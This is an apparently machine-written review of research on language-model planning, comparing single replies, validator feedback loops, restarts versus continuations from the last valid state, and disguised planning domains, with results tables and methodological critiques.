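GPT-5.2 has a setting for how much reasoning it does before answering. Waugh tested five levels.

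| Effort | Single reply, 300 puzzles | Interactive | Average cost of a reply and a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0 of 30 | – and $0.61 |
| Low | 2.3% | 3 of 30 (10.0%) | $0.07 and $0.60 |
| Medium | 9.3% | 7 of 30 (23.3%) | $0.47 and $2.81 |
| High | 20.7% | 11 of 30 (36.7%) | $1.07 and $7.30 |
| Highest | 27.0% | 47 of 84 (56.0%) | $3.76 and $9.74 |

Waugh describes the rise in single-reply scores as an 81-fold improvement. That ratio is unstable because it compares 81 solved puzzles with one. The scores certainly rose, and the measured increase is probably too small because technical failures went from 3 to 132 between the last two levels.

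From these results and Claude's, Waugh concludes that reasoning depth and iteration are separate capabilities. The best support comes from two generations of Claude Opus without extended thinking. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 each solved one of the 300 puzzles in a single reply, but with the tools 4.5 solved one of 30 and 4.6 solved nine, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Version 4.6 had improved in some way that single replies didn't measure. However, with single-reply scores this close to zero, we can't tell whether the two versions reasoned equally well, because one might have come much nearer to a solution on most puzzles and still failed them.

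The GPT-5.2 results fit the claim less well. Without reasoning, the model gained nothing from the tools, and its interactive score rose with each increase in reasoning effort. If iteration were a separate ability, it would still have to depend heavily on reasoning.

A simpler explanation is that the interactive mode and extended thinking both give Claude more computation. Without extended thinking, Claude can still write out its reasoning between moves, and this adds up over dozens of turns. With extended thinking, Claude solved 27.3% of the 300 puzzles using a single reply per puzzle, at $3.18 per reply. That is close to the 30% it solved without extended thinking in interactive sessions that cost more than three times as much, though on a smaller and different set. Waugh also observes that the interactive mode compensates for missing internal reasoning, as we would expect if one can partly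 replace the other.

Solving a puzzle in one reply and using feedback may still be separate abilities. In Klissarov and colleagues' training experiments, two versions of one model performed similarly on their first answers but differently once they received hints. To show the same thing with pencil puzzles, an experimenter would need models with equal single-reply scores, well above zero, and would then need to give them equal amounts of computation with the tools.

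### The cost of long sessions

The benchmark's 17,032 runs cost about $28,246, an average of $1.66 each. Interactive sessions cost far more. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, cost $55.57 per session and solved no puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a million-token context cost $169.27 per session and solved seven of 30 puzzles.

As in the colouring loop, each turn normally sends the model the entire history again, so the total input grows much faster than the number of turns. The longest session had 42 times as many turns as the median and, if every turn added the same amount of text, about 1,700 times as much input. Providers often charge less for text they have already processed, so the bill grows more slowly than the input.

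The extra spending isn't necessarily wasteful. At its highest effort, GPT-5.2 cost about $14 per solved puzzle in single replies and $17 in sessions (cost divided by success rate). The figures come from different sets of puzzles, and the session figure is too low because of the missing tokens. Still, the tools more than doubled the number of matched puzzles it solved, at a broadly similar cost per solved puzzle.

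### Whether models had seen the answers

Waugh argues that the models are unlikely to have learned the solutions in training, because puzzlers share links to puzzles for others to solve and consider it bad manners to post the answers. The results support this. A model that remembered the solutions shouldn't need much reasoning to write them down, but GPT-5.2 solved almost nothing without reasoning. Familiarity with a kind of puzzle also didn't guarantee success. GPT-5.2 solved all 15 norinori puzzles but only a third of the Sudokus, which are surely much more common in its training data.

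The argument covers individual solutions but not general methods, which guides to Sudoku and other puzzles explain at length. Puzzles whose solutions follow a repetitive pattern also proved easier. The amount by which a file-compression program could shrink the list of moves explained 38.5% of the variation in success rates between puzzles, while the number of moves explained 9.2%. Waugh suggests that models can extend a pattern from partial progress, which doesn't require working out every step from the rules.

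The argument about solutions no longer holds for models trained after March 2026. According to the PyPI page for the *Pencil Puzzle Bench* software, every record in the public download includes the decoded solution. The download also contains the benchmark puzzles. *Resample the Answer* (2026), a later study of small networks like Sghaier's, had to remove 90 of them before training.

Training on similar puzzles can be enough to score well, even without the benchmark's own answers. Sghaier and colleagues kept the benchmark puzzles out of their training data, and their network solved 91.2% of the 49 test puzzles when each of the hundred runs had 48 steps instead of 16. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 34.7% of them in single replies. Waugh's scores are for models from early 2026 and earlier, which newer ones have since replaced. If a newer model does much better, the improvement could count as evidence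 of better planning only if its developers showed that it hadn't trained on the released puzzles.

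## Restarting from the last valid state

The 8-puzzle tests couldn't show whether continuing was better than starting over, because every retry began from a saved board. *REPOT* (Mazaheri, 2026) compared the two on 775 puzzles, giving the model one more call after a failed plan, either to continue from the last valid state or to start over. Continuing did better for one of the four main model configurations, worse for another and about the same for the other two. In a separate experiment with inserted errors, models recovered far more often when given the last valid state than when given an error message, but one model did even better by starting over.

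### Replaying a plan to its first illegal move

In Mazaheri's method, RePoT, the model writes a short Python program that prints a list of moves, so it can leave the bookkeeping, or even the search for a solution, to the program. GPT-5.4-mini with medium reasoning solved 11.6% of the puzzles when it wrote out its plans directly and 86.3% when it wrote programs. RePoT's scores therefore measure programming as well as planning.

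Let E be the puzzle's rules, s₀ the starting state and π = (a₁, …, aₙ) the plan. The validator carries out the moves in order, and sᵢ is the state after move i. If k is the position of the first illegal move, or n + 1 if every move is legal, then

REPLAY(E, s₀, π) = (P, sₖ₋₁, εₖ).

Here P is the list of valid moves before the error, sₖ₋₁ is the checkpoint, and εₖ is the error message, which is empty if every move was legal. The replay does not call the model. The full method is as follows:

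1. Ask the model for a program, run it and read the plan from its output.
2. Replay the plan.
3. If the resulting state meets the goal, return the plan.
4. Otherwise, ask the model for a program that prints the remaining moves from the checkpoint.
5. Replay those moves from the checkpoint and add the valid ones to P.
6. Count the puzzle as solved if the new state meets the goal.

The prompt in step 4 contains the problem, the goal, the current state, the last four valid moves, the error message and a list of the legal moves, so the model gets more from the validator than saved progress.

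How useful a checkpoint is depends on the plan. For example, in a small version of Checkers Jumping, one of the puzzles in the test, two red pieces start on the left and two blue ones on the right, with a gap between them. The colours must swap sides. Pieces move only forwards, by sliding into the gap or jumping over one piece of the other colour, and the solution takes eight moves.

| First plan | Last valid board | What remains |
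|---|---|---|
| Three correct moves, then an illegal one | R B R B · | Five moves to the goal |
| Both red pieces slide forwards, then an illegal move | · R R B B | No legal move |

The mistake in the second plan was the second slide, but that slide was legal, so the validator doesn't report an error until move 3. No continuation from the checkpoint can succeed, though a retry from the start still could.

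### Continuing compared with a fresh retry

The 775 puzzles included 250 Blocksworld, 225 Checkers Jumping, 200 Tower of Hanoi and 100 river crossing problems. Four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, attempted 120 of them. Each method allowed at most two calls per puzzle.

| Model | One attempt | With a fresh retry | With a continuation | Continuation minus retry, in points (95% interval) |
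|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 86.3% | 96.6% | 96.9% | +0.3 (−1.4 to +1.9) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, medium reasoning | 81.3% | 84.1% | 87.7% | +3.6 (+2.2 to +5.4) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no extended thinking | 83.1% | 87.5% | 86.1% | −1.4 (−3.1 to +0.3) |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 58.7% | 68.0% | 61.4% | −6.6 (−9.4 to −3.7) |
| Gemma 4 26B | 49.2% | 54.2% | 69.2% | +15.0 (+4.2 to +25.0) |
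| GPT-OSS 20B | 48.3% | 59.2% | 62.5% | +3.3 (−6.7 to +13.3) |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 55.0% | 61.7% | 58.3% | −3.4 (−10.8 to +4.2) |
| Nemotron-3 Nano 30B | 25.8% | 34.2% | 10.8% | −23.4 (−31.7 to −15.0) |

Mazaheri's explanation is that more capable models make more valid moves before their first error, so a continuation has more to build on. Across combinations of model and puzzle type, continuing did tend to work better where failed plans had more valid moves before the first error. But the way the experiment was run could also explain much of the pattern in the table.

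All calls used temperature zero, but the answers still varied, much more for some models than for others. The next table covers puzzles where the first plan failed in both the retry run and the continuation run.

| Model | Failed at first in both runs | Solved by continuing | Solved by a fresh retry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 23 | 14 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 112 | 20 | 4 |
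| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 103 | 13 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 226 | 0 | 19 |

Judging by the average number of calls, Gemini failed about 130 to 140 puzzles on the first attempt in each run, so most of its failures were on the same puzzles both times. Its retries probably repeated much of the same work, and a higher temperature might have reduced or removed the advantage of continuing. GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning failed about 85 puzzles on the first attempt in one run and 110 in the other. Only 23 puzzles were the same, so most of its failures were slips that another attempt could avoid.

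Each method also generated its own first answers, which makes the open-weight results hard to interpret. RePoT returns any first plan that works, so it can't score below its own first attempts. But Nemotron solved 25.8% with one attempt and 10.8% with RePoT, so its first attempts in the RePoT run must have been much worse than those in the single-attempt run. The drop therefore can't come from poor repairs by a weak model, which is Mazaheri's explanation.

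Saved progress can't explain most of Gemma's 15-point advantage, because when Gemma failed, it had usually produced an empty plan, as had GPT-OSS and Qwen. With no progress to save, the "continuation" starts from the original position, with an error message and a list of legal moves added. Those additions, or better first attempts in that run, could explain Gemma's gain.

Mazaheri also tested RePoT on 378 Blocksworld problems from PlanBench, a benchmark by Valmeekam and colleagues. Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 79.9% to 91.3%, GPT-5.4-mini from 55.0% to 64.3% and Gemini from 98.9% to 100%. This test didn't compare RePoT with fresh retries, so it can't show how much the checkpoints contributed.

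### When a continuation should win

Mazaheri gives a condition for when repair beats a fresh retry. Let p be the share of puzzles that the model solves at once, and q the share that it fails but with a valid beginning from which it could recover. Repair solves a share r of these recoverable failures. A fresh retry solves a share b of all failures and a share b′ of the unrecoverable ones. Repair wins if

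q(r − b) > (1 − p − q)(b − b′).

Suppose a model solves 800 of 1,000 puzzles on its first attempt, and that 150 of its 200 failures are recoverable. Repair succeeds on 60% of the recoverable failures, and a fresh retry succeeds on 50%. Each method succeeds on 10% of the other 50.

- Repair adds 90 + 5 puzzles and ends at 895, or 89.5%.
- A fresh retry adds 75 + 5 puzzles and ends at 880, or 88%.

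In the condition, b is the retry rate over all 200 failures, so it is 80/200 = 0.40, not 0.50. The left side is 0.15 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0.03 and the right side is 0.05 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.015. The difference of 0.015 matches the gap of 1.5 points.

The condition reduces to r > c, where c is the success rate of fresh retries on the recoverable failures alone. The number of recoverable failures affects the size of the difference between the two methods, but not which one does better. This assumes that both methods do equally well on the unrecoverable failures, which may overestimate repair, because when the first plan is empty, the repair prompt still includes an error message that could mislead the model.

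Recoverable failures are also hard to identify in advance, because the validator shows only that the opening moves were legal. Mazaheri tried a rule that starts over if the first plan is empty or less than 15% valid, and otherwise continues from the last valid state. If the dead-end checkers plan above had eight moves, 25% of it would be valid, so the rule would continue from a board with no legal moves. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) instead starts over when revisions stop changing the answer, using the remaining computation for a new one.

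### Recovery from inserted errors

Mazaheri tested what helps a model recover by following a correct plan for about a third of its length, inserting one wrong move and asking the model to take over. Each condition used the same 550 errors.

| What the model received | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| Error message | 20.7% | 3.1% |
| Last valid state and the wrong move | 83.1% | 40.4% |
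| The same, plus the legal moves | 78.5% | 37.6% |
| Approval or rejection of one move at a time | 13.1% | 4.5% |
| RePoT's repair prompt | 80.7% | 59.6% |
| The same, without the recent valid moves | 76.9% | 53.8% |
| Checkpoint information, but a new plan from the start | 82.4% | 94.5% |

Giving the models the last valid state instead of the error message raised recovery by 62 points for Gemini and 37 for GPT-5.4-mini. Adding the legal moves didn't help. Mazaheri concludes that checkpoint information matters much more than a textual error message.

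The size of the gap is convincing, but its meaning is less clear because the paper describes the error-message condition in two ways. According to the main text, the model saw only the message, but according to an appendix it also saw the state after the wrong move. If the appendix is right, the model saw a state in both conditions, but a different one in each. Some of the states after the wrong move may also have been dead ends, like the second checkers board.

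GPT-5.4-mini recovered from 94.5% of the errors by starting over but only 59.6% by continuing from the checkpoint, even though the saved moves came from a correct plan. Mazaheri suggests that a single call sometimes can't reach the goal from the middle of a puzzle. Another likely reason is that it's easier to write a program that solves the puzzle from the start. The usual short program for Tower of Hanoi assumes that all the disks begin on one peg, and it doesn't work from an arbitrary position.

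A model that can solve the puzzle from the start also doesn't need to recover from anything. In the main experiment, Gemini solved 81.3% of the puzzles in a single attempt and GPT-5.4-mini solved 86.3%, not far from their restart scores here. The results table has no condition in which the model started over without checkpoint information, so we can't tell whether that information contributed to the 94.5%.

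The one-move-at-a-time method also had access to the last valid state, but recovered from only 13.1% and 4.5% of the errors. Mazaheri writes that every method with checkpoint information exceeded 70% on Gemini and 30% on GPT-5.4-mini, but this method did not. In the 8-puzzle, models that chose single moves from a list of legal moves also failed, even though a program tracked the board for them. A correct state seems to help only when the model can plan several moves from it.

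### Choosing where to resume

Agents, models that act through software tools, must also choose between starting over and resuming when something goes wrong in a long task. In *Repeating Work Can Lower Energy per Successful Goal in LLM Agents*, Panigrahy, Abkin and colleagues (2026) interrupted 30 tasks with a tool failure near the end. The agent finished 28 correctly after starting over, 24 after resuming, and 26 after resuming with a description of the tools' actual state. These differences could be due to chance, and the researchers had chosen tasks that the model reliably solved, which favours starting over. Resuming still used less energy per successful task, at 1,510 joules compared with 1,833 for starting over. After early failures, when there was less work to save, starting over used less energy.

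An agent can also go back further than the last valid state. In *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini worked on 82 engineering tasks and were told only the first requirement they had failed. Agents that continued from the current state stopped improving earliest. Agents solved more tasks when they started over with notes from earlier attempts, and the most when they returned to a checkpoint they chose themselves. By returning to an earlier checkpoint, an agent can avoid a dead end like the one in the checkers example.

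Going back also removes failed steps from the context. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model kept going for longer when its prompt contained fewer of its own past turns, and so fewer of its errors. But this can't fully explain Mazaheri's restart result, because RePoT's repair prompt already leaves out the rest of the failed plan.

### What a list of violations leaves out

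If a validator returns only the rules that a plan broke, the model must work out the state at the point of failure by simulating its own moves. It may fail at this even if it could revise the plan if given the correct state. Such a test may measure how well the model tracks state more than how well it revises plans. In the 2023 Blocksworld loop, for example, VAL could report that the red block wasn't clear, but GPT-4 had to work out where the other blocks were.

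This applies only to plans whose steps change the state. In graph colouring, GPT-4's context contained the whole colouring, so losing track of the state can't explain why feedback did no better than fresh retries.

Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Heterogeneous Reasoning in Large Language Models*, more directly separated the effect of saved progress from that of state tracking. They trained small Qwen models to write out searches in which each step marks a state as new or already visited. In 767 failed searches, the first error was a wrong mark. They kept everything before that error and sampled new continuations, of which 16.5% succeeded. When they also supplied the correct mark, 44.5% succeeded, and correcting the whole step raised this only to 45.4%. Most of the benefit came from correcting whether the state was marked as new or visited, although supplying the mark also did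 a small part of the search for the model.

A missing state causes a different problem. In *Dude, Where's My State?*, Mehrotra, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) hid earlier results that four models needed for a later step. Accuracy on the affected steps was 11.3% without the missing result and 100% when the researchers restored it. In a validator loop, the starting state and the moves are usually still in the prompt, so the model has the information but must work out the current state itself.

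Telling a model where an error occurred may also not be enough. *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026) restarted 12 models just after real mistakes by agents. On one set of tool-use tasks with known fixes, the models corrected 10 of 228 errors without help, and telling them that an error had occurred, or where, changed almost nothing. When told what the action had changed and how to undo it, they corrected 70, but completed the task in only 37 of those cases. Many such mistakes are legal actions that return a success message, so a validator that looks for the first illegal move would miss them.

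## Disguised planning problems: what the loop says about planning and recall

In *Agentic LLM Planning via Step-Wise PDDL Simulation*, Göbel, Lorang and colleagues (2026) showed a model the state after every action in Blocksworld. It solved only three more of 102 problems than it did with fresh retries, which suggests that losing track of the state isn't the only reason models fail at planning. They suspect that the model mostly recalled solutions. Disguised problems, which replace the familiar words, test this more directly, and the best models of early 2026 solved nearly as many disguised tasks as ordinary ones. But those tests scored single attempts, so they can't show whether a model can use a validator's messages without familiar words.

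### One action at a time

PyPDDLEngine, the program in this study, simulates planning problems step by step. Claude Haiku 4.5 could use it to list the legal actions, carry out one action, return to the start, review its past actions or validate a whole plan. After each action, the program returned the new state and reported whether that state met the goal. Haiku therefore had a record of its past actions and could backtrack, unlike the models in the 8-puzzle test with legal moves.

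In the other condition, Haiku wrote a complete plan and, if the plan was invalid, started again from the original prompt without feedback. This condition, which the paper calls direct planning, is the fresh-retry control. Both conditions had 180 seconds per problem, as did two configurations of Fast Downward, a conventional planner. One stops at its first plan, and the other keeps looking for shorter ones.

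| Method | Solved | Ran out of time | Gave up | Tokens per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Downward, either configuration | 87 of 102 (85.3%) | 15 | 0 | – |
| Haiku with fresh retries | 65 of 102 (63.7%) | 37 | 0 | 44,705 |
| Haiku with PyPDDLEngine | 68 of 102 (66.7%) | 28 | 6 | 254,796 |

The gain of three problems could easily be chance. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval for the difference from about 10 points in favour of retries to 16 points in favour of the engine. The engine used 5.7 times as many tokens per solution as retries did, and 14.4 million more in total. Haiku also declared six problems unsolvable and stopped early, although fresh retries solved four of them.

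Göbel and colleagues blame the kind of feedback, because the engine confirms that an action is legal but leaves the model to judge whether it is getting closer to the goal. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) makes the same observation about Blocksworld, where a plan can satisfy every precondition for many steps while taking apart useful stacks. Göbel and colleagues propose adding an estimate of the distance to the goal after each action. That would test their explanation, but the engine would then do some of the solving, as the hint does in the 8-puzzle.

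The time limit may also have held the engine condition back. Haiku took between 108 and 136 seconds to produce a 186-action plan for a problem that neither Fast Downward nor fresh retries solved. At that pace, 180 seconds allow roughly 250 to 310 actions. For problems 80 to 90, even Fast Downward's shortened plans averaged 328 actions. Fresh retries solved half of these problems, and the engine condition solved a fifth.

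### Do short plans show recall?

The suspicion of recall comes from the length of Haiku's plans. On most of the 49 problems that all four methods solved, Haiku's plans were shorter than Fast Downward's, even though one configuration of Fast Downward spends its remaining time shortening plans. The table shows the average number of actions per plan in the middle of the benchmark, where the differences were largest.

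| Average actions per plan | Problems 30–40 | Problems 40–50 | Problems 50–60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, fresh retries | 59.7 | 78.0 | 99.5 |
| Haiku, PyPDDLEngine | 60.3 | 78.6 | 124.5 |
| Fast Downward, shortened | 63.3 | 92.6 | 144.5 |
| Fast Downward, first plan | 164.3 | 197.1 | 215.5 |
| Number of problems solved by all four | 6 | 7 | 4 |

Göbel and colleagues argue that a model that solves a problem step by step should sometimes produce a valid but clumsy plan, and should improve it with feedback. Haiku seemed to have either a nearly optimal plan or none, which they consider more consistent with remembered solutions than with step-by-step planning.

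However, a simple method produces fairly short Blocksworld plans without recalling particular problems. It leaves every block that is already in its final place, puts all the others on the table, and then builds the required stacks from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any valid plan must move it at least once, so the result is at most twice as long as the shortest plan. On problems 30 to 40, the shortest plans average no more than Haiku's 59.7 actions. The simple method would therefore average at most 119.4, well below the 164.3 in Fast Downward's first plans, so beating those plans is not evidence of recall. The bound is too loose to show the same for the shortened plans, but the search that produced them had only three minutes to deal with large problems.

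Short plans are also more likely to pass the validator, because a long plan has more chances to go wrong. If a model gets each action right 99% of the time, a 60-action plan is valid 55% of the time and a 120-action plan only 30%. The plans that pass will be shorter on average than all the plans the model writes, and most of the clumsy ones will not appear in the results.

Haiku may have recalled solutions, since the problems come from a public planning competition and may have been in its training data. It may also have recalled the general method and applied it to new arrangements, which would involve both recall and planning. Göbel and colleagues acknowledge that only experiments with less familiar domains could confirm their account. They cite the sharp drop in earlier models' performance on disguised problems, but didn't test Haiku on any.

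### Frontier models on disguised tasks

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested disguised problems that were much harder than those of 2023. They first published the study in November 2025 and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains, such as running an elevator or painting floor tiles. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks, compared with five in the original GPT-4 tests.

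Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the formal description of the task and two worked examples from other domains. VAL checked the plans. The conventional planners had 30 minutes per task. In the disguised version, random strings replaced the names of all actions, facts and objects.

| Solver | Standard tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised tasks solved, of 360 | Disguised total as a share of standard |
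|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 88% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 | 100% |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 | 100% |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | 100% |

GPT-4.1's result resembles GPT-4's in 2023, when disguising the tasks removed nearly all of its successes. If the names had made no difference, the chance that all 20 solved tasks would be standard ones would be about one in a million. GPT-4.1 clearly depended on familiar names, but its failure on every disguised task doesn't prove that it did no planning. It was already close to its limit on the standard tasks, and a slightly higher error rate per action is enough to make a long plan fail.

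The 231 disguised tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved are hard to attribute to recall of familiar wording. Its written reasoning shows that it often recognised the domains from their structure, identifying Sokoban, for example, from the grid and the pushing of boxes. Corrêa and colleagues report that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. Disguise lowered its total by seven tasks in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others. If recognition explained its success, the loss should have been larger in the domains it didn't recognise.

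Even the small loss may not be entirely due to missing meaning. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) notes that renaming also changes how the text divides into tokens. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens. The choice of new names matters too. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) uses a second model to read failed attempts and describe which counterintuitive names caused the failures, so a test can include names that are harder than random strings.

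*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) separated the effect of names from that of structure by renaming the same 40 Blocksworld problems in stages. The paper measures structural difficulty by the length of the shortest plan, which renaming doesn't change. A standard planning heuristic that ignores the facts an action makes false ranked problems by this length about as well in a separate disguised set as in ordinary Blocksworld.

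Qwen 2.5-72B, an older open model, did do worse when names were replaced. It solved 27 problems with the original names, 25 with a quarter of the names replaced, 19 with half, 15 with three quarters and 16 with all of them. It never refused to answer, and the additional failures came from malformed or illegal actions. The names therefore mattered, but the model still solved 40% of these short problems without them.

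The study also shows why the ordinary and disguised versions need to use the same underlying problems. On separately generated sets, the same model solved 30% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of disguised ones, which Debnath and colleagues can't explain.

The most direct sign of recall comes from an older experiment in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024). A model trained to plan in ordinary Blocksworld tended to answer disguised problems with the original Blocksworld actions. The prompt didn't include those actions, so they must have come from training.

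### What a gain from the loop can show

A model that only recalls can still gain a lot from a validator loop, because a sound validator picks out its lucky guesses. The improvement over a single attempt therefore isn't evidence of planning.

An improvement over fresh retries is more informative, because it means that the feedback or the history made later attempts better. This probably happened with o1-preview on 110 long Blocksworld problems in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*. The model solved 26 at the first attempt and 108 (98%) within seven rounds of the loop. The study had no fresh retries, but if the true success rate per attempt was 23.6%, even eight independent attempts would solve at most

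1 − 0.764⁸ = 0.88,

or 88% of the problems, and fewer if they differ in difficulty. The names were the ordinary ones, however, and the study never ran the loop on disguised problems.

A model can also use the messages without planning ahead. Suppose that red, blue and green blocks are on the table and the goal is to stack red on blue and blue on green. The first plan puts red on blue and then tries to pick up blue, and the validator reports that blue isn't clear. A solver that only patches the error takes red off again and puts blue on green. The validator then reports that red isn't on blue, and the solver adds the missing move, which gives a valid plan with eight actions. A solver that plans ahead puts blue on green first and needs only four. Both solvers benefit from the feedback, but four of the actions in the patched plan are unnecessary.

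A solver can patch a plan by recalling text about stacked objects or by using the rules to find an action that makes the missing fact true. Disguising the problem should prevent patches based on recall but not those based on the rules.

| How the solver responds to an error | Gain over fresh retries, familiar names | Gain over fresh retries, disguised names | Wasted actions in repaired plans |
|---|---|---|---|
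| Makes another guess from memory | None | None | Few |
| Patches it with a remembered remedy | Yes | Little or none | Many |
| Patches it using the stated rules | Yes | Yes | Many |
| Reconsiders the whole plan using the rules | Yes | Yes | Few |

Therefore, if a model's gain from feedback persists when the problem is disguised, and grows when the messages are more detailed, that is good evidence that the model works from the rules. It doesn't show that the model looks ahead. GPT-4 gained from first-error messages in Blocksworld but not in its disguised version, which best fits the explanation that it remembered a fix.

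One training experiment suggests that detailed reports can help in a disguised domain. In *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, Verma, La and colleagues (2025) used VAL's reports to train the small model Llama-3-8B, then tested it without feedback on 100 problems per domain. Replacing bare verdicts with detailed reports raised its score from 89% to 94% in Blocksworld and from 49% to 64% in Mystery Blocksworld, the disguised domain. GPT-4 showed the same 15-point difference in Mystery Blocksworld. The larger effect there could still be chance. Because the reports changed the model's weights, the experiment also doesn't show that a model can use such a report in a prompt.

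The absence of a gain is also ambiguous. In Li and Li's 64-attempt experiment on formal proofs, Qwen's solve rate was about 24 points higher with the right error messages than with messages of similar type and length from other problems. The loop did no better than fresh retries, so a comparison with those alone would have missed this effect.

### Trial, correction and lost state

A model that needs several tries may still be planning. People try a sequence of moves, notice a problem and go back, and conventional planners search through many possibilities before they find a solution. *Search, Fail, Recover* trained the small model Qwen3-4B on searches that included backtracking. It solved 50.4% of the Blocksworld tasks, compared with 29.4% after training only on correct solutions. Backtracking helped with only slightly more than 11% of the tasks that became solvable with this training, so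 learning from failed searches may also have improved the model's first choices.

A model can also score low on a single attempt because it loses track of the current state, rather than because it can't plan. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four older models without built-in reasoning on 40 solvable tasks. When the models wrote complete plans, 89% of the failed plans contained an illegal action. Far fewer were legal throughout but missed the goal. We would expect this pattern if the models often knew roughly what to do but made mistakes about the current state.

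The same models did worse when they acted one step at a time, and the best score fell from 78% to 40%. They could ask for the current state at any time but did so before only 7.3% of their actions, and one illegal action ended the run. This format did not make the task harder, because a model could still write a complete plan first and then carry it out. GPT-4o had solved nearly twice as many of these tasks with complete plans, so its 40% understates its planning ability. Mazaheri's finding that the last valid state helped far more than an error message also supports this conclusion.

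This objection also applies to disguised problems, since random strings are harder to keep track of than red and blue blocks. That difficulty could explain the rise in illegal actions in Debnath and colleagues' experiment just as well as recall could.

But losing track of the state can't explain every failure. In *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*, a model trained on ten domains wrote plans for two unfamiliar ones. The plans mostly respected the preconditions but often looped or wandered without reaching the goal. Haiku received the correct state after every action in PyPDDLEngine and still failed a third of the problems, although the time limit may account for some of these failures. These results suggest that models have difficulty choosing actions that lead to the goal, even without losing track of the state.

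### An experiment that combines the controls

In 2025, Stechly and colleagues combined disguised problems, several levels of feedback and fresh retries, but GPT-4 solved so few of the disguised problems that a modest gain would have been hard to detect. No experiment published in 2026 appears to repeat this with a model that can solve enough of them for such a gain to be detectable.

Such an experiment could use the task generators from Corrêa and colleagues' study, with task sizes chosen so that the model solves between a third and a half at the first attempt. Rovers would be a good domain because Gemini 3.1 Pro never identified the disguised version, and it solved 16 of 45 standard tasks and 15 disguised ones. Each task would appear in three versions: one with its original names, one with random strings, and one with unrelated ordinary words that take up about as many tokens as the originals.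 The third version would remove the helpful meanings without lengthening the text.

All conditions would start from the same failed plan and allow the same number of further attempts at a temperature above zero.

| What the model receives after a failure | What the condition helps to measure |
|---|---|
| The original prompt only | Success with fresh retries |
| Its failed plan and a bare verdict | The effect of seeing the failed plan |
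| The same, plus the first error | The value of naming the broken rule |
| The same, but with an error from another plan | Whether the content of the message matters |
| The failed plan, the first error and the state before it | How much of the difficulty is lost state |

The main result would be how much the gain from feedback differs between tasks with familiar names and tasks with disguised names. With 360 tasks per condition and success rates near 50%, this difference would have a standard error of about 5 points, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference of about 15 points. Comparing results task by task would make smaller differences detectable. The researchers should also report the scores at equal numbers of tokens.

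If naming the error helped only with the original names, the model would probably be relying on fixes it remembered. If the gain returned with disguised names once the model also received the state, the better explanation would be that it had lost track of the state. If naming the error helped about as much with all three sets of names, and clearly more than the wrong message did, that would show the model was working from the rules.

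The validator also needs a fixed reply for when a model labels a solvable problem impossible, which would probably happen more often on disguised problems. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, o1-preview made this mistake on 11.5% of solvable Blocksworld problems with random names and on none with ordinary names.

To tell whether a model is looking ahead or only patching errors locally, the experimenters could compare the length of each repaired plan with the shortest known plan. They could also add Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can never come out, so changing the plan only where a later error appears can't fix it.
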